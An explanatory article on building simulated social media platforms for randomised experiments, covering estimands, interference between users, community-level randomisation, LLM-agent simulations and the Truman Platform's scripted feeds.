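# Simulated social media platforms for randomised experiments

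## What simulated social media experiments are and why researchers run them

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), researchers built an online forum where groups of people discussed set topics, including universal basic income and the health benefits of oats, in ten-minute rounds. They randomly assigned each group to write without help or with access to one of four AI tools. The forum logged every comment, reaction and use of a tool.

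That forum is an independent research platform, an imitation of a social media service that researchers build and run without the cooperation of a commercial company. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for controlled environments that reproduce the experience of social media while letting researchers control the design and who sees which version. Some of these platforms copy a particular service in detail, including its buttons, while others don't resemble any specific service. Researchers use all of them to answer causal questions about how a change to a platform affects the people who use it.

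### The parts of a platform

Most social media services centre on a feed, the ordered list of posts a user sees. A service usually holds far more posts than anyone will read, so it orders them with a ranking algorithm, which may be a simple rule or a trained statistical model. A simple algorithm shows the newest post first, while commercial ones tend to favour posts that a user seems likely to react to or spend time on. The order matters because people's attention declines as they scroll. *Yourfeed* (Epstein and Lin, 2022) measured how long people kept each post of an imitation feed on screen, and found that the top post got the most time and the bottom post the least.

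An affordance is an action the interface offers or invites, for example through a Like button, a share arrow, or an empty box with the words "What's on your mind?" above it. Rewording that prompt is a small change to an affordance, but nobody outside the company can make it on Facebook. Neubrander and colleagues could make it on their own platform, in an experiment on curiosity.

Many of the newer platforms also rely on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text that continues whatever text it is given. Researchers can give the model the latest posts in a feed and a persona, which describes a person's age, political party and interests, and ask it to write the reply that person would write. This lets a small team fill a platform with simulated users that reply to posts.

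### What random assignment does

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example the question of whether warning labels on misinformation make people less likely to share it. Comparing users of a live platform who saw many labels with users who saw few would mix the effect of the labels with differences that existed before any label appeared. The first group probably saw many labels because their feeds contained many false posts, and people with such feeds may share false posts readily anyway.

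A randomised experiment removes that problem by assigning participants to groups at random. One group receives the treatment, the change whose effect the researchers want to know (here, a feed with labels). The other, the control group, receives the same feed without labels. Random assignment is unrelated to participants' age, politics, temper or any trait the researchers didn't think to measure, so the two groups are alike on average before they open the feed. Any difference that appears afterwards could come from the treatment, luck or both.

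Let Y(1) be what a person would do with the labels and Y(0) what the same person would do without them. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person gets only one of the two feeds. But if researchers assign the feeds at random, the control group's average estimates what the treated group's average would have been without labels, so the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect. If 12% of treated participants and 20% of controls share a false post, the estimated effect is a drop of eight percentage points. This estimate still has some error, because one group may happen to contain more eager sharers. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so having four times as many participants halves it.

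Two things in this sketch, the estimand and interference, need more care on social media than in, say, a drug trial. The estimand is the exact quantity the experiment is meant to estimate, including for whom and compared with what. Interference occurs when one participant's treatment changes another's outcome, which happens easily when participants read each other's posts. Experimenters often deal with interference by assigning whole groups to the same condition, as the forum study with the AI tools did.

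### Why researchers build their own

Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish three obstacles that outsiders face on commercial platforms: outsiders cannot change the system, they can observe only part of it, and they do not know how its internal processes produce what they observe. The first is the most serious for an experiment, because researchers who cannot change the system have no treatment to assign.

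Companies can change any part of their platforms, and they routinely run large experiments on their users, mostly without publishing them. They occasionally let academics take part, as Meta did with experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Condom-Tibau and colleagues call such arrangements "rare, ad hoc, and highly selective". Even in these collaborations, outside researchers can only request changes, which the company's staff then make. Epstein and Lin also worry that a company that supplies the data can set the research agenda and favour academics whose interests suit its strategy.

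Observation has become harder too. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API (application programming interface, which lets one program request data from another) in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X previously offered flat plans at $200 and $5,000 but now charges by use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). According to X's price list, pay-per-use customers can read up to 3 million posts a month, and need an Enterprise plan to read more. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded after a year's work that researchers still face significant barriers; *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) notes that the restrictions also make it harder to evaluate whether measures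 against online harms work.

The European Union has gone furthest in the other direction. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, a group that has included Reddit since August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. For Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, writing in *Open Sesame?* (2026), this ends the era in which access depended on a company's goodwill. They are probably right about the principle. The practice is slower:

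- For public data, the platforms themselves vet the applicants. TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. Among 17 applicants to X who reported their experience, the average wait for a decision was 69 days.
- For non-public data, such as records of what users actually saw, the European Commission (2025) published the detailed rules in July 2025, and national authorities do the vetting. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) put the number of applications at 49 by 19 May 2026, all still under assessment.
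- Both routes serve only research on "systemic risks" in the EU. That is a broad category, but a study of an election campaign in the United States falls outside it.

The data that platforms provide through official channels can also be incomplete. For *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026), Bekavac and Palmieri ran automated accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post those accounts received, and then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of them. TikTok's tool returned 32 of the 186 data fields that a web browser receives, and the missing fields were largely those that show how the company governs its platform, such as moderation labels and markers for demoted posts. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025,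 partly for obstructing researchers, and X has until about January 2027 to carry out an agreed plan for better access. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, with the support of the US Justice Department, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

If every eligible researcher received complete data under Article 40, descriptive research would benefit greatly. Experimenters still could not, for example, hide the Like button from a random half of users, because Article 40 lets people outside the company see data but not change the platform. Better data access therefore does not make independent platforms redundant.

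Researchers have other ways around the obstacle. A browser extension can relabel or reorder posts on a participant's screen, but it cannot change how the service ranks and distributes them. Researchers can also post from their own accounts on a live platform, but the people they study may never learn of the experiment, and the service still controls who sees the posts. Bluesky comes closer to giving researchers real control because it lets outsiders write feeds and moderation tools for ordinary users, and Condom-Tibau and colleagues make a good case for using it. An imitation platform gives researchers more control but lacks the live setting. It also makes consent simpler, since everyone on it has signed up for a study, and nothing that happens there affects a participant's real account.

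### Four kinds of platform

Independent platforms differ most in who is on them. Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi (2026) survey existing tools roughly along these lines in *VIRENA*, which describes a platform at the University of Zurich. Two of the examples below, the Truman Platform (DiFranzo and Bazarova, 2018) and OASIS (Yang and colleagues, 2024), come from their survey. OASIS can run up to a million language model agents at once.

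| Who is on the platform | Example | Who or what researchers observe |
|---|---|---|
| One participant among scripted accounts | Truman Platform | A person's reactions to posts and replies written in advance |
| One participant among AI-run accounts | Spark Social, by Neubrander and colleagues | A person's behaviour in exchanges with a language model that answers as other users |
| Several real participants together | The forum in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* | People, and the conversations they produce between them |
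| Agents only | OASIS | The output of language models that play users |

The differences in the last column determine what researchers can conclude from a result. On the Truman Platform every participant sees the same content, so the researchers know exactly what each person responded to, but the accounts cannot depart from their script to respond to what a participant has just written. AI-run accounts can, but two participants in the same condition soon have different feeds because each has prompted different replies. When several real people share a platform, researchers can study group behaviour, such as whether a group drifts towards agreement, though they lose control over what each person reads.

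An all-agent platform has no human users. If labels reduce sharing there, the finding is that a particular language model, given particular instructions, shared less. The simulation alone cannot show whether people would do the same. But it lets researchers run experiments at scale and test changes that would be too expensive or too harmful to try on people.

Some studies fit more than one row of the table. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared human-only discussions with discussions that included AI-run accounts, some with personas and some without, all on the same interface. VIRENA also allows scripted posts, AI-run accounts and several live participants in a single session.

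### Four kinds of validity

Researchers judge experiments by several kinds of validity. A study has *internal validity* if the treatment, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups. If the feed with warning labels also loaded more slowly, a drop in sharing might come from impatience rather than the labels. Random assignment would not prevent this problem, because it only protects against differences between the people in the two groups.

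*Construct validity* concerns whether what researchers measure represents the idea they want to discuss. Counting Likes as evidence of persuasion is a construct validity problem because people also like posts out of politeness or because a joke was good.

*External validity* is the extent to which an effect holds for other people, places and times. A label that works on paid American adults in an election year may have no effect on teenagers in Brazil.

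*Ecological validity* is how closely the setting and the behaviour in a study resemble those outside it. In Epstein and Lin's imitation feed, pressing "share" sent the post to nobody. (Usage varies here. Condom-Tibau and colleagues fold the choice of outcome measure and the make-up of the sample into ecological validity, where others would speak of construct and external validity.)

Small features of the setting may change behaviour a great deal. The 876 participants in Epstein and Lin's feed shared 7.7% of the posts they saw, compared with 32.5% in an earlier survey experiment of the usual type, which shows posts one at a time. Layout may not explain the whole gap, because the figures come from separate studies, but a fourfold difference is a reason not to use the sharing rate in any artificial setting as an estimate of the real one. It is less clear that estimates of effects are unreliable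 too, since a label could cut sharing by a third in both settings even though the starting rates differ.

Ecological validity (how closely a study resembles the real setting) is easily confused with external validity (whether its results hold elsewhere), and the difference matters for these platforms. An effect found on a crude imitation may occur widely, and one found on a close copy of X may not occur on X itself. *Outer Limits* (2026), which deals with experiments inside Reddit's own interface, explains the problem well. A rebuilt platform lacks the social world of the original, including the audience a user expects to be read by and the habits of the community they are posting in. Participants may still find the copy engaging, so a feeling of artificiality is not necessarily the main problem. Where audience and community habits shape the decision to reply or share, an experiment on the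 copy can have high internal validity without showing what would happen on Reddit.

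## Stating the causal question and choosing what to randomise

Researchers who want to know whether a design change makes users less hostile need to define the estimand before they build a platform. On social media, that includes deciding whether the people around a user also get the change. This decision largely determines whether to randomise posts, people, whole communities or, in an all-agent simulation, complete runs of the software.

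### Potential outcomes and the no-interference assumption

Suppose the change is a prompt that asks users to reread a post before they publish it, and the outcome is the number of hostile posts a user writes in a week. The *potential outcomes* of user i are then Yᵢ(1) with the prompt and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the *average treatment effect* (ATE) is their average difference over all n users in the population:

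ATE = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

This formula assumes that Yᵢ(1) is a single number, which is true only if user i would write the same number of hostile posts with the prompt regardless of who else has it. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that applied researchers seldom state it, although the average treatment effect is ill-defined without it. If Ana is calmer when her friend Ben has the prompt, the number of hostile posts she would write with the prompt depends on whether Ben has it too. In a community of 20 people there are 2²⁰ ways to assign the prompt, about a million, and Ana could in principle behave differently under each.

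The general notation therefore replaces the 1 or 0 with Z, the list of everybody's assignments. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) treats each person's outcome as a function of this whole list, and defines the average treatment effect as the contrast between treating everyone and treating no one. Felton separates that contrast from a smaller one:

- The *local* effect compares a world in which only user i has the prompt with a world in which nobody has it.
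- The *global* effect compares a world in which everybody has the prompt with a world in which nobody has it.

Felton writes about trials in which people quit social media. These trials typically ask scattered individuals to stop for one to three weeks, while the public argument is about what happened when American teenagers joined en masse. A teenager who quits alone may still see posts on her friends' phones, and her friends may make plans online without her. A small benefit in such a trial is therefore weak evidence against a large effect of mass adoption. This reasoning is sound, but it isn't evidence that the large effect exists.

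Researchers should choose which effect to estimate based on the decision it will inform. A user deciding whether to turn on an optional prompt needs the local effect, while a regulator considering making it compulsory needs the global effect.

The estimand should also specify people's history with social media. Felton notes that quitting after years of use may not reverse the effects of joining. Participants on simulated platforms also bring habits from Instagram or X, so a ten-minute session without a Like button estimates the effect of briefly removing a familiar button, which may bear little relation to the effect of never having had one.

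### The same change in five experiments

An invented example shows how far the local and global effects can diverge. Suppose every user follows this rule:

hostile posts per user = 10 − 2 × (own treatment) − 3 × (share of others treated)

Suppose each user writes 10 hostile posts when nobody is prompted to reread their own posts. If only one user gets the prompt, that user writes 8, so the local effect is −2. If everyone gets the prompt, each user writes 5, so the global effect is −5. The extra reduction of 3 occurs because users whose neighbours are calmer have less to be angry about.

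| Experiment | With prompt | Without prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the users of one large shared community | 6.5 | 8.5 | −2 |
| One participant among accounts that behave like untreated users | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Whole communities with no contact between them | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Whole communities, with a fifth of contacts outside the community | 5.3 | 9.7 | −4.4 |
| All-agent simulation, all agents or none | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

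In the shared community, half of each user's neighbours have the prompt, which lowers the number of hostile posts by 1.5 for treated and untreated users alike. Comparing the two groups cancels out this reduction. The random assignment worked, and −2 is a correct estimate of the effect of a user's own prompt, but it is less than half the effect of giving everyone the prompt. Recruiting more users would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to that larger effect. The control group is also a poor guide to the platform without the prompt, since its members write 8.5 hostile posts rather than 10.

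With a single participant among scripted accounts, the rest of the community cannot change. The difference is −2 whether the script imitates untreated users (the hostile feed, 8 against 10) or users who all have the prompt (the calm feed, 5 against 7). Researchers could get −5 by comparing a participant who has the prompt in the calm feed with one who lacks it in the hostile feed. But they would have to know beforehand how much calmer to write the calm feed, and that is most of what they set out to learn. AI-run accounts do react to a calmer participant, though the reaction comes from a language model.

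The invented rule may also be simpler than reality, because it assumes that a user's own prompt works equally well however other users behave. If the prompt instead works better among calm neighbours, the rule needs another term, such as −1 × (own treatment) × (share of others treated). The one-participant experiment then gives an effect of −2 with the hostile script and −3 with the calm one. Researchers who report only one of these effects should say which script they used, because it is part of the estimand.

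Condom-Tibau and colleagues use *experimental isolation* to mean that one unit's treatment is independent of other units and other interventions. They rate imitation platforms and simulations highly on isolation and live platforms poorly, but warn that isolation often means removing the interactions that make up real social media. In the example, the experiment misses the −3 because a participant among scripted accounts is perfectly isolated from other participants.

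Randomising whole communities recovers the full −5 if users read only people in their own community. If a fifth of the people whom each user reads belong to other communities, half of them treated, the estimate shrinks to −4.4. Such links between communities are hard to avoid on live networks. *Ego Group Partition* (2024) links the bias of these designs to the number of ties between clusters, and describes the method as unworkable on highly connected networks. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) makes a similar point, citing the "six degrees of separation" in large social networks, where almost everyone is a few steps from everyone else. One of the better reasons to build an independent platform is that researchers can draw the boundaries themselves and leave out any link between communities.

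Researchers can measure the two parts of the effect separately by randomising in two stages. They first randomly assign each community a low or high share of treated users, say 20% or 80%, and then randomly choose which of its users to treat. Under the original rule, treated users write 7.4 hostile posts and untreated users write 9.4 in the 20% communities, compared with 5.6 and 7.6 in the 80% communities. The difference between treated and untreated users within each community gives the −2. Untreated users write 1.8 fewer hostile posts in the 80% communities than in the 20% ones, and scaling that 60-point difference in share up to 100 points gives −3. The two parts add up to −5, provided that the relationship is linear all the way to 0% and 100%, where the experiment has no data.

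Interference can also occur within one person. Researchers often randomise posts, so each participant sees some with a warning label and some without. This is efficient because every participant serves as their own comparison. But a reader who has seen several labels may assume that someone has checked the unlabelled posts and found them accurate. The experiment then estimates the effect of a label on one post in a partly labelled feed. Researchers need to randomise whole feeds to measure how the labelling policy affects sharing overall.

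### Interference in two real trials

There is little good evidence on how much interference matters outside invented examples. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) presents a trial that the Indonesian polling firm ran with Princeton University between November 2025 and January 2026. The 1,502 participants were adults in 30 provincial capitals who used social media daily or almost daily. The researchers asked 399 of them to deactivate social media alone for a month and 701 to do so with any willing adults in their household, and left 402 as controls. On a wellbeing index from 0 to 100, the gap to the control group grew by 0.8 points among those who quit alone and by 1.6 points among those whose household was asked to join in.

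That pattern fits the idea that other people's use matters, but the trial doesn't establish it. Only the household condition had a statistically significant effect on overall wellbeing, but it also had far more participants, so an effect of the same size was more likely to reach significance there. SMRC reports no direct test of the difference between the two conditions. Depression, by contrast, improved more when people quit alone (2.1 points relative to control) than in the household condition (1.4 points). Felton, apparently discussing the same trial, gives a compliance rate of around 33% among the other household members and calls the evidence suggestive. Because so many of them kept using social media, the household condition fell short of a global change even within the home.

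A much larger trial, on X itself, used the two-stage design. For Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, the treatment was a video advertisement in which Nigerian celebrities spoke against ethnic hatred. The researchers sorted users who had engaged with hate speech into 4,253 clusters according to who mentioned whom, and randomised the clusters. They then flipped each person's assignment with a probability of 0.18, which left some untreated users among treated neighbours and the reverse. The analysis covered 73,136 users. Hate posts fell by 2.5% among users assigned to the video. Since X delivered it to only 45.8% of them, Jahani and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who actually received it, at 5.5%. (On an independent platform these two estimands nearly coincide, because researchers can build the treatment into the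 feed.)

The share of a participant's neighbours who were treated had no detectable effect on the participant. This is not very surprising, since only 3.39% of the accounts participants reposted belonged to other participants. The interference appeared among 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts participants had often reposted before it began. For each extra percentage point of such an account's audience in the treatment group, participants reposted its hate posts 2.9% less. Reposts by people outside the trial fell by 2.1%, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.075).

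Felton distinguishes *sample* non-interference, which means that participants do not affect one another, from *population* non-interference, which means that no one in the population affects anyone else. In Nigeria, the first may well have held, but the second failed. A comparison of treated and untreated participants could therefore be sound while missing part of the campaign's effect.

The Nigerian result also points to a risk with small platforms. Twenty people who read everything the others write are in far denser contact than those X users were, so interference between them could be much stronger. If it is, randomising whole communities would correctly estimate the effect on the simulated platform but exaggerate the effect on X.

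### The price of randomising communities

Members of the same community tend to end up alike, so each additional member adds less information than an unrelated person would. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) describes the trade-off in general terms: grouping people who affect one another reduces bias and increases variance. For communities of equal size, a standard formula gives the size of the increase, known as the *design effect*:

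design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each community and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between communities. If ρ is 0, members of a community are no more alike than strangers, and grouping them doesn't reduce the precision of the estimate. If ρ is 1, all members of a community have the same outcome, so a community of 20 provides only as much information as one person.

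In a trial with 1,200 people in 60 communities of 20 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The variance of the estimate is then 1.95 times what it would be with 1,200 independent people, so the trial is about as informative as one with 1,200 / 1.95 ≈ 615 independent people. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance error, is √1.95 ≈ 1.4 times as large.

Randomising communities is often worth the loss of precision. Suppose hostile posts per user have a standard deviation of 4. With 1,200 independent people, half of them treated, the standard error would be about 0.23, and a 95% confidence interval around −2 would run from −2.45 to −1.55. With communities as the unit, the standard error would be about 0.32, and the interval around −5 would run from −5.63 to −4.37. The second interval is wider, but it is more useful to a regulator who needs the global effect,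 because the first estimates a different effect.

Adding people to existing communities is a poor way to buy back the lost precision. With ρ held at 0.05:

| Communities | People in each | Total people | Design effect | Equivalent independent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 1.95 | 615 |
| 60 | 200 | 12,000 | 10.95 | 1,096 |
| 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 1.95 | 1,231 |
| 240 | 5 | 1,200 | 1.20 | 1,000 |

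Doubling the number of communities reduces variance more than making each one ten times as large. Splitting the same 1,200 people into groups of five instead of twenty also reduces variance, but it changes the estimand, because a conversation among five people is a different setting from one among twenty. Holding ρ constant across group sizes is also a simplification, since one person can probably set the tone more easily in a small group.

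The value of ρ is hard to guess in advance. People in the same school or village already resemble each other before a study begins, but on an independent platform researchers can assign strangers to communities at random. Members then have little in common at the outset, and most of ρ develops during the experiment as they imitate and provoke one another. Researchers can therefore estimate ρ from a pilot with real interaction, but not from a questionnaire given before the session. A pilot is worth running because at ρ = 0.3 the same 1,200 people would be equivalent to only 179.

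The analysis has to use the unit that was randomised, which in the forum experiment with AI writing tools was the group. Treating each member's comments as independent in such a study makes the standard error too small, so one quarrelsome group can produce a statistically significant result.

### Randomisation when every user is an agent

An all-agent simulation hardly needs random assignment to make its groups alike. Researchers write or generate every persona, and can load the same personas, network and opening posts into both conditions. The rest of the run is harder to hold fixed, because the language model normally picks each word partly by chance and the software may also choose at random which agent acts when. Researchers set a *seed*, a number that starts the sequence of random draws, and vary it from run to run.

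Simulations with artificial agents can also give a whole population the prompt, then reset it and withhold the prompt from the same population, which is impossible with people. This is the global comparison that a regulator wants. However, the result depends on how the agents respond. If the agents reread their posts but ignore their neighbours' tone, the invented effect might be −1. If they mirror each other's tone more strongly than people do, it might be −7. The −5 in the invented rule is the effect for people, and the simulation doesn't guarantee that its agents will match it. Researchers who treat only half the agents in each run also bring back the shared-community problem, in which each group's figure depends on the other group.

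When agents read and answer each other, the independent unit is the run. Suppose researchers compare one run of 500 agents with the prompt to one run of 500 without it. A statistical test that treats the 1,000 agents as independent will probably give a tiny standard error. But one hostile exchange on the first simulated day may have influenced everything that followed in its run, in which case the two runs differ because of that accident. With only one observation per condition, researchers cannot estimate how much two runs under identical conditions would differ. If agents answer a question separately and never interact, researchers can count their answers as separate draws from the model.

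Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, repeated each condition in 30 independent runs and used the run as the unit of analysis. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each covering 30 simulated days and differing only in the seed. It criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs. If the average number of hostile posts has a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs, the difference between two conditions with 30 runs each has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/30), or about 0.21. A study that compares six changes to a platform needs a set of runs for each change.

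Matching can reduce that error. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) paired each treated run with a baseline run that had the same model, agent profiles, world description and starting conditions. The treatment added one sentence to every agent's profile. The outcome was how much faster white households moved out of a simulated residential block than Black households did. A sentence about not wanting to live where most neighbours "are not your own kind" widened that gap from 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points per period, averaged over twelve matched pairs. If the correlation between paired runs is 0.5, the standard error of 0.21 in the example above falls to about 0.15. The gain shrinks as the paired runs diverge, which happens once one agent answers differently and others react.

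*Too Human to Model* (2025) is more sceptical of such experiments, arguing that language model agents lack clear experimental levers. In a conventional simulation, researchers can change one number with a social meaning, such as the share of similar neighbours below which a household moves, and hold the rest constant. But a sentence in an agent's profile can alter its behaviour in many ways at once. This is a serious objection to treatments made of words, and Liu and colleagues partly concede it, since they found that different wordings of an aversion to inequality could move the outcome in opposite directions. The objection is weaker against changes to the platform. The code that decides whether a feed shows the newest posts first is separate from the agents, so researchers can change it without altering a persona, although how the change affects the outcome may remain unclear.

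### Sampling uncertainty and model uncertainty

The standard errors so far describe *sampling uncertainty*, which is how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the same procedure. More runs reduce it, but they do not reduce *model uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the agents respond as people would.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the difference with a yes-or-no outcome for which the true human proportion is 0.4 and the model's is 0.6. An ordinary 95% interval from ten simulated answers runs from about 0.30 to 0.90, which is almost useless but does contain the human proportion. With 10,000 answers, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.61 and excludes the human proportion, because the extra answers give a more precise estimate of the model's own average.

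Language models' answers can differ widely from people's. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models with human survey data and found that, more than 60% of the time, a sample of two people came closer to the population than the models did. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but researchers would still need to compare them with people to show this.

Using several models is a reasonable check, but weaker than it looks. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites evidence from six models that agreement between models can hide errors they share. The same evidence is more encouraging for experiments, because a shared error can cancel out when it affects both groups equally. If overly polite agents write 4 hostile posts where people write 10, the prompt could still reduce both counts by 2. Whether the error cancels has to be tested separately for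 each treatment.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, put the problem in terms of two estimands. One is the average effect of a treatment on people, τ_H, and the other is its average effect on simulated subjects, τ_L. They identify two ways in which these can come apart:

- The personas may not match the population. Researchers can supply age, education and ideology, but the unmeasured traits and the ways in which traits combine may still be wrong.
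- A model may respond differently to the treatment even when the persona is accurate, because it answers from its training and its instructions, without a person's memories, emotions or incentives.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second kind of match may be easier to achieve, because the text of the scenario supplies the treatment directly. In their foreign-policy experiments, simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons between groups. The argument is more doubtful for changes to a feed. People see one or two posts at a time and lose interest as they scroll, whereas an agent typically receives a batch of posts as one block of text. Moving a post from first place to tenth may therefore be a different treatment for an agent than for a person.

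The estimand of an all-agent experiment is therefore the average effect of the change on one model's output, over random draws, for a given set of personas, instructions and software. Averaging over several models and wordings, as Liu and colleagues did, broadens the estimand to cover those models and wordings. Repeating one wording many times only makes the estimate for that wording more precise.

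To turn such a result into an estimate for people, researchers need data from people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast two approaches in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The first is to improve prompts and models until simulated answers seem interchangeable with human ones. The second, statistical calibration, combines simulated answers with a smaller set of human ones and uses the differences between them to correct the estimate. Under explicit assumptions, the calibrated estimate remains valid even when the model is wrong, and it can be more precise than an estimate from the human data alone.

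Huang and colleagues use human data differently, to decide how many simulated answers to count. They take earlier questions for which human results exist and check how often the interval from k simulated answers misses the human average. They then choose the largest k for which the miss rate stays below a set limit at k and at every smaller value. A model that represents people badly gets a small k and a wide interval, however many answers it could produce. Applying this method to a social media platform would require a collection of similar platform experiments with known effects on people, which are much harder to find than old survey questions.

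## Building a scripted feed for a single participant

Participants cannot affect one another if each has a separate copy of the platform, on which every other account is scripted. Dominic DiFranzo and Natalie Bazarova built the Truman Platform this way at Cornell University in 2018, to study what makes people step in when they witness bullying online. The name comes from *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that everyone around him is an actor. Cornell Social Media Lab's *Citation and Papers* lists later studies that used the platform to examine misinformation, moderation and how much people disclose about themselves.

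### Writing and scheduling the feed

Truman comes with a ready-made food site, EatSnap.Love, which looks much like Instagram. In *Initial Experimental Design*, the Cornell Social Media Lab recommends giving participants a cover story, typically that they are testing a new app. Because the story deceives them about who else is on the site, they need a clear debriefing afterwards.

Researchers begin by writing the scripted accounts, each with a username, a short biography and a profile photo. Cornell Social Media Lab's *Best practices for simulation building* mostly recommends consistency. Two accounts shouldn't post from the same kitchen unless they live together in the script. Some profiles should have gaps, because most people don't fill in everything, and participants shouldn't be able to find the photos easily on Google Images. Researchers then write the posts, including some spam and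 petty quarrels, and after those the comments. The lab suggests writing all of one account's comments in one go, in character.

The number of likes on a post is part of its content too. In *Behavioral contagion on social media*, Masur, DiFranzo and Bazarova (2021) used Truman to study self-disclosure. They think users probably infer what a community approves of from the posts that attract likes and friendly comments. Researchers who compare two kinds of post should therefore give both similar numbers of likes, unless likes are the treatment.

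Every post and comment has a time relative to T₀, the moment the participant joins. *Defining your Simulation*, by the Cornell Social Media Lab, gives the examples of −12:30, for an event twelve and a half hours before the participant joins, and 62:31, for one more than two and a half days after. Participants can therefore start on different days and still get the same sequence.

Participants may still see different things. Suppose a bullying comment is set to appear 5 hours and 30 minutes after a participant joins. Someone who joins at 9 a.m. can read it from 2:30 that afternoon. Someone who joins at 9 p.m. can read it from 2:30 the next morning, and by breakfast newer posts may have pushed it down the feed. Random assignment balances such differences across conditions on average. Researchers can undo that balance if they drop everyone who never saw the comment, because the treatment may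 affect who sees it. Notifications, for instance, may bring people back to the site more often. Comparing everyone assigned to one condition with everyone assigned to the other is safer.

Participants who post a photo expect some response, so researchers also script likes and comments for it. They cannot know in advance what the photo will show, so the lab recommends comments that would suit almost any photo, such as "Love this!" There should be only a few of these comments, because newcomers may become suspicious if their first photo is the most popular on the site.

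### Assigning conditions and collecting the data

Researchers name the conditions in a settings file, then use a column in the content spreadsheets to mark which condition shows which account, post or notification. Cornell Social Media Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the site reads from a database, not from the spreadsheets, so researchers must reload the database after every edit to avoid testing the old version.

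An experiment on content needs no programming beyond this, but an experiment on the interface does, such as one that adds a count of the people who have viewed a post. To test two such features, researchers normally need four conditions: neither feature, each one alone, and both. If they compared only neither with both, they could not tell which feature caused a difference.

The Cornell Social Media Lab's *Launching Your Study* advises researchers to test every condition for the full length of the study, then run a pilot with both people they can interview and paid online participants. It also advises changing the site's name, logo and appearance enough that it doesn't look identical to earlier Truman projects. This is sensible because people who have already been debriefed about EatSnap.Love are unlikely to believe in it again. Most studies also include a questionnaire before and after.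 An identifier from the survey software Qualtrics is passed from the first questionnaire to the platform and then to the second, so researchers can match each participant's answers to their behaviour.

At the end, a script exports a file with one row per participant. The columns described in Cornell Social Media Lab's *Exporting Study Data* include:

- the text of every post and comment the participant wrote
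- the identifiers of the posts and comments they liked or flagged
- the accounts they blocked, reported or followed
- the seconds they spent on the site and the pages they visited

The total number of flags is rarely the right outcome measure, because a participant may have flagged the spam. Researchers should label the bullying posts in advance and count only the flags on those. The lab also lists viewing times among the exported data, but its column descriptions don't mention them, so anyone who needs them should check the pilot file.

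### Other tools for the same design

The Mock Social Media Website Tool gives researchers a similar degree of control over each post. Jagayat and Choma (2022), in *Conducting Experimental Behavioural Research Using a Mock Social Media Website*, taught researchers to install it on their own computers, choose which service to imitate and translate the interface. Yourfeed, an imitation feed by Epstein and Lin, leaves out the social setting, with no post authors or user profiles, because they wanted to reproduce how people divide their attention in a feed. Researchers define the conditions on a web page, and the software generates a link that assigns each visitor to a condition.

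*The (Mis)information Game* (Butler, Lamont and colleagues, 2022) adds simple consequences for how participants respond to posts. In an experiment, each post appeared on its own page, and participants had to like, dislike, share, flag or skip it before continuing. Each choice changed their follower count and a credibility score that started at 50. One participant started with no followers and finished with 53.

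| Tool | What researchers can vary | What it records | Skill needed | Dated signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | Accounts, posts, comments, notifications | Likes, flags, comments, blocks, follows, time on site | Spreadsheets and some server work; programming for interface changes | 2023 version of the code; studies up to 2024 |
| Mock Social Media Website Tool | Every detail of each post, the service imitated, the language | Likes, shares, replies, participants' own posts | Installation on a local computer | Workshop in 2022 |
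| (Mis)information Game | Posts, sources, engagement figures | One choice per post, follower and credibility scores | No programming for a standard study | Experiment with the same scores in 2024 |
| Yourfeed | Sets of posts, their order, engagement figures, visual style | Viewing time, likes, shares, bookmarks | A web form; programming for a custom ranking algorithm | Paper in 2022 |

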